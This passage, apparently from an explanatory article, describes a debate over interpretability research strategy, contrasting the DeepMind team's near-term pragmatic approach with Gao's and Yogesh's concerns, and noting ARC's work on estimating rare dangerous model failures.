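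Much of the disagreement is about how soon research should pay off and what future AI will look like. The DeepMind team wants its research to pay off within about ten years and gives particular weight to the possibility of AGI arriving within two to five. It expects the first dangerous systems to resemble current language models, so it considers current models the best place to look for methods. Gao expects AGI to look very different, so he values knowledge that does not depend on the details of today's models. One commenter on the DeepMind post objected to planning research around its expected impact at all, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity but thinks too many already do.

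Practical tests can also crowd out research that does not aim at immediate use. In the 2026 blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh distinguishes a scoreboard for understanding a model from one for changing its behaviour. Research that has to beat simple methods at changing behaviour may never get the chance to succeed at understanding. The modular addition result would probably have failed such a test in 2022. It explained the model very well but did not make any AI system safer.

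The two sides agree on one kind of evidence. The DeepMind team says it would welcome a complex method from ambitious research if the method demonstrably worked on an important task. ARC's work on rare behaviour could provide such a method. If a method developed on tiny networks could estimate how often a language model fails dangerously, and do so better than testing with the same amount of computation, the research behind it would count as safety science because of its practical use.
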